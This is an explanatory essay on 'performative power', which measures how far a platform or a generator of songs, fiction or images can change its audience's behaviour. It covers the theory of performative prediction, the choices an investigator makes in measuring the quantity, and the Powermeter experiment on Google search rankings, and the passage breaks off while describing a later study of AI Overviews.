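# Performative power: measuring how far a generator of music, fiction or images can steer its audience

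## What does it mean for a model to change the data it faces?

Performative power measures how much a firm can change people's behaviour by changing an algorithm it runs. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed it for digital platforms such as video-sharing sites in *Performative Power*, and defined it, roughly, as the largest average change the firm could cause in a chosen group of people. The measure grew out of work on performativity, which is the effect of a deployed model on the data it later receives. A traffic forecast has this effect because drivers read it and respond, whereas a weather forecast does not change the weather.

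Suppose drivers are leaving a stadium by either the highway or a back road, and a navigation app publishes a forecast of the share who will take the back road. In this invented example, a forecast of 20% makes the back road look empty, so 68% of drivers take it. A forecast of 80% makes it look crowded, so only 32% do. Better records of past traffic would not have made either forecast accurate, because drivers responded to the forecast itself. But a forecast of 50% would be accurate if the share taking the back road falls at a constant rate as the forecast rises from 20% to 80%.

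Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer by showing that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast, like the 50% above, comes true after it is published.

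Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, fed routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other providers into a traffic simulator for three Italian cities at the morning peak. When every driver followed the app, the number of road segments in use was 12 to 14% lower in Florence, 10 to 14% lower in Rome and 4 to 7% lower in Milan than when drivers found their own way. When fewer than about a quarter to a half of drivers followed it, the number rose slightly, so the same software spread traffic out when few drivers used it and concentrated traffic when all of them did.

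Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves wrong because drivers respond to them, but recommendations tend to bring about what they predict: a site predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently, and the visitor clicks. This can also happen in medicine, with worse consequences. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying, where a bad prognosis can lead doctors to withdraw treatment that might have kept the patient alive.

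A song generator can also change the data it later receives. Suno, which turns a typed description into a finished song, has a "magic wand" button that rewrites the style part of the description. According to Suno's help page *My Taste*, the rewritten text reflects the user's "listening and creation habits", and the feature is on by default. Suppose a listener asks for a sad acoustic song, the model happens to add strings, and she plays the song a lot. The next week she clicks the wand, the word "strings" appears in her description, and Suno now has a record of her asking for strings. The help page describes only the mechanism, so whether this happens often enough to matter would have to be measured.

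### Performative prediction

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence like "I promise", which does something instead of describing something (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning and gave it a mathematical form.

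In ordinary supervised learning, a developer collects examples, each consisting of some features and an outcome, and picks the model whose predictions have the smallest average error on them. The theory treats the examples as draws from one fixed distribution, D. That works for recognising handwritten digits, because people don't change how they write a seven when a post office installs a scanner. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with a function of θ, the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. This function, called the distribution map, takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that arises after somebody deploys θ.

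*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a simple example in which a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video. The average watch time is the sum of a part that depends on the video's quality and a part equal to β times the predicted watch time. The second part exists because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If β is 0.5, raising a prediction by ten minutes adds five minutes to the average watch time.

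A model's loss, written ℓ, is a score for how wrong it is on one case. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The formula scores θ on a case picked at random after θ has been deployed and people have responded to it. It is difficult to work with because θ appears in it twice, so changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases on which they are scored.

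The basic distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model in March and again in October must produce the same data. That may be close enough for road traffic. It seems doubtful for songs, because people who have heard a style for months respond to it differently than they did at first. Several later papers add memory for similar reasons.

### Stable models and optimal models

A model that influences its own data can count as "best" in two ways. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model induces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, i.e. if it does best when each model is judged on the data that it induces itself.

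In an invented example, a song service fills in a default style for each request, either acoustic or dance, and counts an error whenever the user overrides it. Many users accept the default. With the acoustic default, 60% of requests end up acoustic and 40% dance. With the dance default, 10% end up acoustic and 90% dance.

| | Error on requests made under the acoustic default | Error on requests made under the dance default |
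|---|---|---|
| Acoustic default | 40% | 90% |
| Dance default | 60% | 10% |

The acoustic default is stable. On the requests that arise while it is running, it is wrong 40% of the time and the dance default would be wrong 60% of the time, so a firm that checks its logs has no reason to switch. But the optimal choice is the dance default, with a performative risk of 10%. The dance default is also stable; a problem can have several stable points. The firm could study its logs from the acoustic default for years without discovering that the dance default is better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a firm can verify stability using data from the one model it has deployed, whereas optimality also depends on what would happen under every other model.

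An optimal model can also fail to be stable, which is stranger. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To put numbers on it, let the coin come up heads 70% of the time if left alone, and let every point by which the forecast exceeds 50% add a fifth of a point to the true chance. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then really does come up heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast, for someone who minimises squared error, is about 83%. The true chance under that forecast is only about 77%, so the forecast is wrong by more than six points, and yet its expected squared error is 0.183 against 0.188 for the accurate one. (In general, if the coin's own lean is μ and the forecast's pull is ε, the stable lean is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal lean is μ/(1 − 2ε).)

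A forecaster that influences outcomes can sometimes do better with a wrong forecast than a right one, because a coin that lands heads 77% of the time is easier to guess than one that lands heads 75% of the time. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) splits the squared error into the forecaster's mistake about the average and the remaining uncertainty in the outcome. It shows that a forecaster with influence can lower its total error by accepting a larger mistake in exchange for less uncertainty. Where outcomes follow forecasts, as with recommendations, this pushes outcomes toward the extremes, while a naive forecaster that ignores its own influence and starts from a system at rest leaves them where they were. Where outcomes move against forecasts, as with traffic, the naive forecaster displaces them more. Whether a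 firm disturbs people more by accounting for its influence or by ignoring it therefore depends on the direction of their response.

### Potential outcomes and causal effects

D(θ) is a causal notion that stands for what would happen if somebody deployed θ, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as an intervention. The standard way to describe the effects of an intervention is with potential outcomes. A person's potential outcome under an action is what that person would do if the firm took the action, whether or not the firm takes it. Suppose Ana would play five dance songs in a given week under the acoustic default and eight under the dance default. Both numbers are facts about Ana, and switching her from the acoustic to the dance default would add three songs. But she can have only one of the defaults that week, so nobody can observe both numbers.

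The average effect is easier to estimate than the effect on a single listener. If the service assigns the two defaults to listeners by coin flip, the two groups differ only by chance, so the difference between their average plays estimates the average causal effect. That effect is the difference between the two potential outcomes, averaged over all listeners.

Comparing the same people before and after a change is much weaker evidence, because other things change in the meantime. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, reported in September that Suno had launched its v6 models and would retire all the earlier ones. If Suno's users ask for more choirs and sleigh bells in December than they did in August, the reason may be the season rather than v6. Once the old models are gone, no users remain on them to serve as a comparison group.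 Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, account for outside changes by writing the data at time t as a mixture, (1 − α)D(θ) + αP, where P is a distribution that drifts for outside reasons and α is its weight, which may also change over time. A before-and-after comparison includes changes in both D(θ) and P.

A recent traffic experiment shows what the better comparison requires. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports that Google switched Google Maps between its usual routing algorithm and a modified one on consecutive days, in ten US cities over six months. The modified algorithm steered trips away from roughly a hundred congested road segments per city when a similar route existed. It changed the recommendation for under 2% of trips, and speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2%.

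Google switched whole cities instead of assigning drivers one by one. A driver-by-driver comparison would miss part of the effect, because a diverted car frees up space for everyone behind it, including drivers who got the usual route. Cornacchia and colleagues have this problem in their simulations, where guided and unguided cars mix, and they expect it to make the differences between the two groups come out too small. Listeners who send each other songs would cause the same problem.

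### Recommenders and generators

Most of the literature on performativity and media concerns recommenders, which choose among works that already exist. When a video site changes its ranking, it changes who sees each video but not the video itself. Hardt and colleagues point out that such a change can affect both viewers and creators. Viewers watch more of whatever ranks high. Creators may then adjust the length, type or description of their videos to suit the ranking, but this takes time and depends on many people each choosing to do so.

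A generator makes the work when somebody asks for it. If the firm replaces one model with another, everyone who types the same words gets different songs, and no musician has to agree to the change first. A recommender instead ranks songs that already exist, although a generator that produces several candidates and ranks them is also doing some recommending. The difference matters for measurement because one can observe what happens to a given song when a recommender moves it from fifth place to first, but when a generator is replaced, the old song may have no counterpart.

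The person typing a prompt is both the audience and a supplier of input. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) report a December 2023 experiment that shows this input changing with the model. They asked people to reproduce a target picture in at least ten tries, and randomly assigned them to different versions of OpenAI's image generator without saying which. Among the 1,893 people analysed, those using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer on average than those using the older DALL-E 2, and the gap widened from one try to the next.

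The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which produced about half of the newer model's total gain in similarity to the target. The other half appeared only with the prompts that people had written while using DALL-E 3. In the notation above, the first half comes from scoring the new model on D(old model), and the second from moving to D(new model). Few studies have estimated both for a generator. The total gain was modest, around a fifth of a standard deviation. Because the participants were all working toward a picture that somebody else had chosen, the experiment could show that the generator changed how they asked, but not whether it changed what they wanted.

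### What people consume, create and like

A generator might change what people consume, create, or like, and evidence of one change is not evidence of the others.

Consumption is the easiest to record. When Hardt and colleagues apply their measure to viewers, the outcome is how long each person watches a given genre. Creation covers the requests people type and the songs, stories or pictures they finish and publish. It can also include the work of musicians and writers who never use the generator but hear or read its output.

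A change in what people like is harder to establish than a change in what they do. From here on, a taste shift means a change in what people prefer that lasts when the generator is absent. Suppose a music service switches a listener's default to dance. She plays more dance music because that is what comes up, and her requests start to mention drum machines because the software adds those words. Neither change shows that she has come to like dance music, and she might go back to acoustic songs the day the default disappears. If she were still choosing dance tracks on a different service three months later, that would be a taste shift.

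Some theoretical models assume that a generator shifts its users' preferences. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a generator produces several candidates, users tend to pick the ones closest to their current preferences, and the firm trains the next model on those picks. After each round, users' preferences move a fraction β of the way toward the average of what the new model produces, so a β of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap. This is a reasonable way to study where drifting tastes would lead, but because the model assumes this drift, it can't be used as evidence that real listeners' tastes drift. Testing that requires observing people away from the generator. A firm's own logs cover plays and requests made while the service is running, and they can't distinguish a listener who has changed her mind from one who has left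 the default alone.

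## How is performative power defined?

Hardt and colleagues write the largest average change that a firm could cause as a formula:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summing over every u in U

In the formula, U is the population and u is one person in it, say Ana, the song-service listener from the earlier example. Her outcome under the firm's current conduct is z(u), for example the number of dance songs she plays in a week. F is the action set and f is one action in it, such as switching to a dance default, so z_f(u) is the number of dance songs Ana would play after that switch. The function dist measures the difference between the two outcomes. For single numbers, it can be subtraction with the sign dropped. E averages over chance, because Ana's weeks vary even when the service stays the same. Dividing the sum by |U|, the number of people, gives the average over the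 population.

The remaining symbol, sup, stands for supremum, which is the smallest number that no action's effect exceeds. If the firm has a finite number of possible actions, the supremum is the largest of their effects.

Ana plays five songs a week now and would play eight after the switch, so her distance is three. Suppose Ben would play six either way, so his distance is zero. If Ana and Ben are the whole population and the dance default is the only alternative, the firm's performative power is the average of their distances, 1.5 songs a week.

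On a poster about the paper, Hardt and colleagues describe the measure as the "maximum average treatment effect" of the firm's possible actions. That is nearly right, but the formula takes each person's distance before averaging, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. If the dance default leads half the listeners to play an extra hour of dance music and annoys the other half into playing an hour less, the ordinary average effect is zero, while performative power is at least one hour. The second answer seems better, since the firm has changed how much dance music everyone plays.

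### Four choices for the investigator

To compute P, an investigator must first choose a population, an action set, an outcome and a distance. Hardt and colleagues sketch two sets of choices for the same video site, one for viewers and one for video creators.

| | Viewers | Creators |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People who watch videos on the site | People who run channels on it |
| Action set | Models the site could use to recommend videos | Models the site could use to predict a channel's value |
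| Outcome | Time spent watching one genre | Features of the channel, such as the length and type of its videos |
| Distance | Difference in watch time | Cost of the change to the creator, or its effect on viewers |

The two distances for creators can give very different results. Retitling a video takes a minute, so the change would be very small if distance measures the creator's effort, but it might be large if distance measures the effect on viewers and the new title is misleading.

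The outcome also needs a time window, because a large change in the first week may fade by the third month. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the firm's action and the outcome can belong to different markets, so an investigator could ask how a change to a song generator affects sales of concert tickets.

If the outcome records individual picks, chance can make the firm appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a listener chooses between two songs by flipping a coin, and the firm's action doesn't change her odds. If the flips under the two actions are independent, her picks will differ half the time, so a distance that scores 1 for a different pick will average 0.5. In their example of a site with two display slots, Hardt and colleagues instead record each viewer's probability of choosing each item. The listener's probabilities are the same under both actions, so this outcome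 gives a distance of zero.

### An example with three genres

Listeners on an invented music service spend 50% of their time on acoustic music, 30% on dance and 20% on jazz. Every listener given the dance default would instead spend 40% on acoustic, 40% on dance and 20% on jazz. The outcome is a list of the three shares, which changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

A common distance between such lists is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences, here 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. It counts each shift in listening time twice, once for the genre that loses the time and once for the genre that gains it, so 0.2 means that a tenth of listening time has changed genre. The largest possible value is 2, for someone who drops every genre they used to play.

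Now suppose the investigator cares about all the music listeners in a country, and only 20% of them use the service. The average distance is 0.2 for those users and at least zero for the other 80%, because a distance can't be negative. The average over all listeners is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. It could be higher if people who don't use the service hear its songs at parties, or if the firm has a stronger action than the dance default.

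The same argument works for any group U′ that makes up a fraction α of the population U, and it gives what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the decomposition property:

P(U) ≥ αP(U′)

The definition lets an investigator measure an effect among users and multiply it by their share of the population. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applies a similar method to web search, multiplying the share of a shopping site's visitors who arrive through Google by the fraction of those visitors that Google could redirect. A firm with an enormous effect on very few people can thus have the same power as one with a slight effect on nearly everyone.

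Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the rule for cases with no interference, meaning that one person's outcome doesn't depend on what the firm shows other people. The arithmetic above doesn't need this assumption, but an investigator would likely estimate P(U′) from a small trial, which does need it. A trial of the dance default on one listener in a hundred would probably miss part of the effect, as with the diverted drivers, because the test listeners' friends would still be sending them acoustic songs.

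A population average also doesn't show who changed. A value of 0.04 could mean that a fifth of listeners moved a tenth of their time to another genre, or that 2% of listeners replaced everything they play. Hardt and colleagues mention that one could extend the definition to effects that differ between people, but don't pursue it. For now, an investigator worried about a small group has to define the population as that group alone.

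### Why one action gives a lower bound

P is the supremum of the effects of all the actions in the set, so the effect of any one action is a lower bound on P. This matters because a firm that runs a large model has more possible actions than anyone could test. If an investigator finds that the dance default moves listening by 0.2, the service's performative power is at least 0.2. The evidence can come from an experiment, or from records of a change the firm has already made, if the investigator can separate its effect from everything else that happened at the time.

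An experiment usually understates even the effect of the action it tests, because it compares the averages of two groups, and opposite changes cancel in those averages. In the earlier case where half the listeners gained an hour and half lost one, even a perfectly run experiment comparing average hours would measure a difference of zero. The result can be smaller than the average of the individual distances but never larger. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove this for clicks on search results, where the difference between two click rates is a lower bound on performative power.

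A large effect from one action shows that the firm has power, but a small effect doesn't show that it lacks power, because it may have a stronger action that nobody tried. To establish that P is small, an investigator would have to test every action in the set or assume something about how people respond. An investigator who tries thirty defaults on small groups and reports the biggest difference will also tend to overstate that default's effect, since the biggest of thirty noisy estimates is usually partly luck. An action's true effect is a lower bound on P, but an estimate of that effect needs a margin of error before anyone can use it as one.

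### Prices, rivals and the firm's aims

P contains no prices, no list of competitors and no profit function. Hardt and colleagues count this as a main advantage, because economists often struggle to say where a digital market begins and ends. They leave the market out because its effects are already in people's behaviour. If listeners have a good alternative and would leave as soon as the service annoyed them, then z_f(u) is what they would do after leaving, so a regulator would measure the alternative's effect even without knowing it existed.

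This only works if the outcome covers what people do elsewhere. Suppose Carla plays ten hours of acoustic music a week, and the service switches to the dance default. She moves to a rival and plays the same ten hours there. In the first service's logs, her acoustic listening falls from ten hours to zero, which looks like great power over her. If the investigator records all her listening, the distance is zero, and the service has only lost a customer. So the investigator may need data from the rival or from Carla, even though she needs no model of the rival.

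The 2022 definition also leaves out the firm's aims. Hardt and colleagues write that an investigator need not know what the firm is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds. If the dance default would change what everyone plays, that effect counts in full even if the service would lose money. By contrast, *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) describes performative power as the ability to steer users in directions that benefit the institution.

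A firm's aims can still affect its measured performative power through the action set. When Hardt and colleagues analyse competition between two firms, they let each firm use only models that don't lose it money, and their result depends on that restriction. An investigator could likewise exclude changes that would bankrupt a song service, but she would then need to know something about its finances.

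### What is the change measured from?

Besides the four ingredients, the definition requires choosing a starting point from which to measure distance. In the original formula, this is implicitly whatever people do under the firm's current conduct. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues make it explicit by naming a reference action, a₀, and comparing every alternative with it.

Suppose acoustic music takes up 50% of listening now, one alternative default would lower that to 30%, and another would raise it to 70%. If the outcome is the acoustic share, the service's power measured from today is 20 percentage points. If the service were already using the first alternative, its power would double to 40 points, even with the same actions and listeners, because it could move the share from 30% to 70%.

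Measuring from a new starting point can at most double performative power, P, as long as that starting point is itself in the action set. The distance between two actions' outcomes is at most the sum of their distances from today's outcome, and each of those distances is at most P. Hardt and colleagues use this step in an appendix to show that any two actions in the set produce data distributions at most 2P apart.

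A starting point outside the set has no such limit. In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen uses one for scientific forecasts, measuring from what would have happened if nobody had issued the forecast. The equivalent for a song generator would be a world without the generator. Measuring from there is reasonable, but the result could be far larger than the effect of swapping one default for another, and an investigator shouldn't compare the two numbers.

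The result also depends on the starting point. If the service switched from acoustic to dance three years ago and its listeners have since come to prefer dance music, switching back might now change very little. Measured from today, the service could then appear weak precisely because its earlier switch had a lasting effect. If tastes had stayed the same, switching back would undo the change and the service would appear as powerful as before. To measure the effect of what the firm has already done, the investigator should start from the old default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner allow the measure to be applied either to what a firm could do next or to what it has already done.

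### Power that a firm never uses

P measures a firm's capacity to steer its audience, because it is the largest effect of any action the firm could take. A service might test the dance default on a representative sample of its listeners, find that their listening moves by 0.2, and abandon the idea. The service would still have performative power of at least 0.2, even though it has steered almost nobody.

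This agrees with how philosophers often use the word. *Lecture I* (2024), a lecture on governing "the algorithmic city", holds that one party has power over another if it can exercise that power. Van Basshuysen also treats performative power as a capacity, but he attributes it to forecasts and models, while Hardt and colleagues attribute it to firms. If he predicted that a bank would collapse tomorrow, probably nothing would happen, but the same prediction from an influential economic think tank might start a run on the bank. In his account, the effect depends on how many people a prediction reaches, whether they accept it, and whether it is relevant to them.

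Stable listening habits are therefore no evidence that a service lacks power, since habits would also be stable if the service had power and didn't use it. P doesn't measure how likely the firm is to use its power, whether doing so would be profitable, or whether it would leave anyone worse off.

The investigator must judge which actions a service "could" take. A service may be technically able to fill every playlist with one singer, but its contracts with record labels may forbid it. If the investigator removes forbidden actions from the set, P can only stay the same or fall, so a regulator could reduce a firm's performative power with a rule, without changing the software or the audience. If the investigator keeps every technically possible action in the set, the rule does not change P, even if the firm obeys it.

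### Can an investigator get any number she likes?

Because the investigator chooses so much, someone who wants a large or small number can probably find choices that produce it. The three-genre example shows how easy this is. Every row below describes the same switch to the dance default, and only the outcome or the population changes.

| What the investigator records | Average L1 distance |
|---|---|
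| Shares of three genres, among listeners who get the new default | 0.2 |
| Shares of three genres, in a population where those listeners are 20% and nobody else changes | 0.04 |
| Shares of two categories, with acoustic and dance merged into "popular" | 0 |
| Shares of individual songs, if listeners hear none of the songs they heard before | 2 |

The last two rows are the smallest and largest values that the L1 distance can take. Merging categories never raises the distance and splitting them never lowers it, so an investigator who wanted a particular result could push the distance down or up by changing the categories. Individual songs would be an especially poor choice of category for a generator that makes a new song at each request, because two weeks with the same model would have no songs in common and so be at distance 2.

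Whoever measures P has similar freedom in choosing the action set, because adding actions can never lower P. If the set includes "shut the service down" and the outcome is time spent on the service, then P is at least the time people spend there, so every popular product counts as powerful.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues accept much of this. They call performative power "a family of definitions" and say that each set of choices determines what the resulting number means. In their discussion of limitations, they add that the investigator is responsible for making meaningful choices and needs substantial knowledge of the field to do so. Hardt and colleagues had already left open how best to make those choices for a given market.

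The four rows of the table don't contradict one another, because they correctly answer four different questions about the same event. That works as a reply to the charge that the measure is meaningless, but it is a weaker reply to someone who has to act on the number. A firm and a regulator could each produce a correct value, say 0.04 and 2, and a judge could not tell from the definition which to use. Saying that a service "has a performative power of 0.2" therefore conveys almost no information unless the choices behind the number are also stated.

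Comparing measurements of performative power is somewhat safer than interpreting a single one. If an investigator measures two services the same way, or one service before and after a new rule, switching from hours to minutes multiplies both numbers by the same factor. But choosing a different outcome to measure can still reverse which service scores higher, if one mostly moves people between genres and the other mostly moves them between fast and slow songs.

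In practice, a specific question from outside the theory narrows the choices. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had one because the European Commission had already accused Google of pushing rival shopping sites down its search page and giving its own a prominent box. That accusation largely settled the choice of outcome, which was clicks. For the action set, they chose changes that were milder than the alleged one and that they could make in a browser, so that the result would be a cautious lower bound. An investigator without an accusation can at least fix all the choices, including the starting point, before seeing any data.

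## How was it measured for search engines?

Search engines were a convenient place to start because ranking items is much of what they do, and researchers can record what people click. Marketing researchers had spent years estimating how many clicks an item gains by appearing first. Hardt and colleagues developed a method, the discrete display design, for turning such estimates into lower bounds on performative power.

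### From a swap to a lower bound

The design applies to any service that scores items for each viewer and displays the best ones in order. For example, if a video site with two display slots scores one viewer's top two videos 0.9 and 0.8, it could reverse them by lowering the first score and raising the second by slightly more than 0.05 each. Hardt and colleagues let the action set contain every scoring rule that changes no score by more than δ, where δ is the largest gap between first and second place for any viewer. One of those rules swaps the top two items for every viewer, so performative power is at least as large as the effect of that swap.

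The next step is to find the swap's effect on one viewer, say Dana. Her outcome is a list of probabilities, one for each video she might watch and one for watching nothing. Suppose the swap would lower her chance of watching the top video from 50% to 30%, raise her chance of watching the other from 20% to 40%, and leave a 30% chance that she watches neither. The changes add up to an L1 distance of 0.4. The design uses only the 0.2 drop for the video that used to be on top, which is the kind of change the earlier studies had estimated. Leaving out the other half of the effect can only make the bound more conservative.

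The causal effect of position, β, is the absolute value of the average of this change over all viewers. Opposite changes can cancel in that average but not in P, so P ≥ β.

This conclusion also needs the no-interference assumption, because P concerns a swap for everyone at once, while a study of position usually changes one page at a time. Hardt and colleagues assume that if two scoring rules put the same items in the same order on Dana's page, she behaves the same way under both, however the rules order other people's pages. The effects on single viewers then add up to the effect of a swap for everyone. The assumption is fairly believable for search, because people rarely see each other's results, but much less so for music. If it fails, the effect of a swap for everyone could be smaller than β, and β would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound.

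### The first estimate: search advertising

For their first application of performative power, Hardt and colleagues used a number from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. That study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. When two ads have almost the same score, a tiny difference decides which gets the better slot, so ads that narrowly win or lose should be alike in most other ways.

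Showing an ad in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression (about five clicks for every thousand times the ad appeared). The average click rate in the second slot was 0.0233, so the gain was about 21%. If each search counts as a separate viewer, then P is at least 0.0048. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the firm has a substantial ability to shape which ads people click.

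The 21% is easier to interpret than the 0.0048, which is small mainly because people seldom click ads in any slot. But the percentage depends on the base: the same five clicks per thousand are a loss of 17% when compared with the roughly 28 that the ad would get in the first slot. The argument also has a gap, though I think it is fairly minor for search ads. A regression discontinuity estimates the effect for ads that are nearly tied, but the swap in the theorem also reverses pairs in which one ad is far better than the other. The number is a lower bound only if position matters about as much for those pairs.

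### Powermeter

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran their own experiment without access to Google's ranking software, by rearranging the results page after it reached the user's computer. They wrote a Chrome extension called Powermeter to do this. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random, moved or hid some elements and then revealed the page, usually within about 40 milliseconds. Participants who reloaded the page or repeated the search got the same arrangement.

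On Google, the extension could change the ordinary page in six ways. Three swapped two ordinary results (first and second, first and third, or second and third). Another hid the Shopping box, a panel of products with pictures. The remaining two hid both the box and the ads at the top, and one of these also swapped the first two results. On Bing, the extension only swapped the first two results, because the researchers expected little data.

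The researchers recruited 85 people, in person or by email, and collected 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. They dropped each participant's first four days, when people may act differently because they know they are in a study, and any clicks where the extension could not reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google. The extension sent a record only when somebody clicked, so the click rates below are shares of clicks and exclude searches that ended without one.

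Powermeter randomised searches instead of people, so the same person could see the ordinary page for one search and a rearranged page for the next. The no-interference assumption therefore has to hold between a person's own searches, meaning that a rearranged page must not change how she treats the next one. This was a practical worry, since an earlier experiment on Bing, part of the European Commission's investigation of Google, had ended after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. Powermeter made milder changes, and the people who tried it beforehand gave no sign of noticing them.

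### How many clicks moved?

Moving the top Google result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut the rate to about 16%.

| Change | Fall in click rate, in percentage points | Fall relative to the usual click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google: first result moves to second place | 19 | 44% |
| Google: first result moves to third place | 27 | 63% |
| Google: second result moves to third place | 6 | 39% |
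| Bing: first result moves to second place | 26 | 53% |

If the outcome is whether a person clicks the result that Google would have put first, the largest of these falls in click rate on Google gives a performative power of at least 0.27. The last column shows the relative falls, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call algorithmic distortion. These are easier to compare across results with different click rates, but they aren't values of P.

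The Bing row is based on only about 600 searches, and the researchers advise caution with it. They suggest that position may matter more on Bing because its pages carry more ads and special panels, which push the ordinary results further apart. With so few searches, the difference from Google could also be due to chance.

In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks. A search engine that checked its ranking against its own click records would find support for any of these orders, so the researchers describe them all as close to performatively stable. But Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than its usual second or third result did when moved there, so people were also responding to what the results contained.

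On pages with a Shopping box, the box drew 22.4% of the clicks, mostly from ordinary results. On pages with ads, the ads drew close to 30%. Adding a Shopping box reduced the top result's clicks by 23%, and adding both the box and ads reduced them by 44%. Demoting the result by one place as well raised these losses to 53% and 66%.

The 66% loss is measured against a page from which Powermeter has removed the ads and box, because the extension could hide elements but not add them. The comparison covers only searches for which Google would have shown a box. These made up 3.2% of the data, or around 1,450 clicks divided among seven arrangements. In absolute terms the loss was 25 percentage points. If Google made this change on those pages alone, the average loss over all its searches would be 0.032 × 0.25, or under one percentage point. On this average, swapping the first and third results shows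 far more power, since it applies to every search.

For a site that sells comparisons of products, however, the 3.2% may be most of the searches that matter.

### The Google Shopping calculation

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had argued, among other things, that the Commission's analysis of position effects had methodological errors. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how their experiment could have informed such a case. They imagine a rival shopping site and ask what share of its visitors Google could redirect.

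| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's visitors who arrive through Google | 0.8 | Assumed, though the Commission's decision reports up to 82% for such sites |
| Share of those visits made while the site is among the top two results | 0.7 | Assumed |
| Reduction because the effect may be smaller in second place | 0.8 | Assumed |
| Loss of clicks for the top result | 0.66 | Measured, on pages with a Shopping box |

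The product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30% of the site's traffic. This estimate is cautious because it assumes no effect on visits from lower positions and a demotion of only one place, while the Commission had found that Google often demoted its rivals by several.

Only one of the four factors comes from the experiment, and the researchers call the calculation a thought experiment. The answer depends heavily on the 0.7. If the site were among the top two results for only 30% of its visits from Google, the answer would fall to about 13%. The 0.66 is also questionable because it includes the effect of ordinary ads, whereas the accusation was about demotion and Google's own box. With the measured figure for the box alone, 0.53, the answer is about 24%.

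The 20% reduction for second place is harder to judge. In the plain swaps, the second result lost 39% of its clicks and the first lost 44%, so the reduction looks generous. But ads took clicks mostly from the first result, so the combined change might hurt the second result much less. The calculation also assumes that a shopper who misses the link on Google doesn't reach the site another way, such as by typing its address.

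Even if 30% is a reasonable guess, a court would want the real figures for the site in question. At least the first two are available from web traffic and ranking data.

### Volunteers, small changes and short-run clicks

The 85 participants were people the researchers could reach who were willing to install an extension that monitored their searches. They made more than 500 clicks each, on average, so the data are much more informative about their habits than about other people's. The Commission's decision provides some evidence that the result holds more widely, since it reports a loss of similar size for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom.

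The mildness of the changes matters less, because it only makes the bound of 0.27 more cautious. I'd worry more that the effect could change over time. People click the top result partly because they trust Google to put a good one there, and the experiment didn't change that trust. If Google swapped its first two results for everyone for a year, some people might learn to start with the second, and the effect would shrink. It could also grow, if sites that lost their visitors shut down. Powermeter measured clicks within a search, so the bound applies only to those clicks, not to the effects of a year of swapped results. Clicks also don't show whether people were just as happy with the pages they ended up on.

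### Later experiments and regulation

Nobody appears to have repeated Powermeter as such, and the theoretical literature has mostly moved in other directions. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, for instance, discusses performative power but leaves it out of its formal model. The nearest thing to a successor doesn't use the term at all. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows above or among its search results. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a Chrome extension and kept it for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every summary and moved the other results up, while 396 saw Google as usual. (The rest went to Google's conversational search, and so many of them quit or found ways around it that the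 researchers treat those results as exploratory.)

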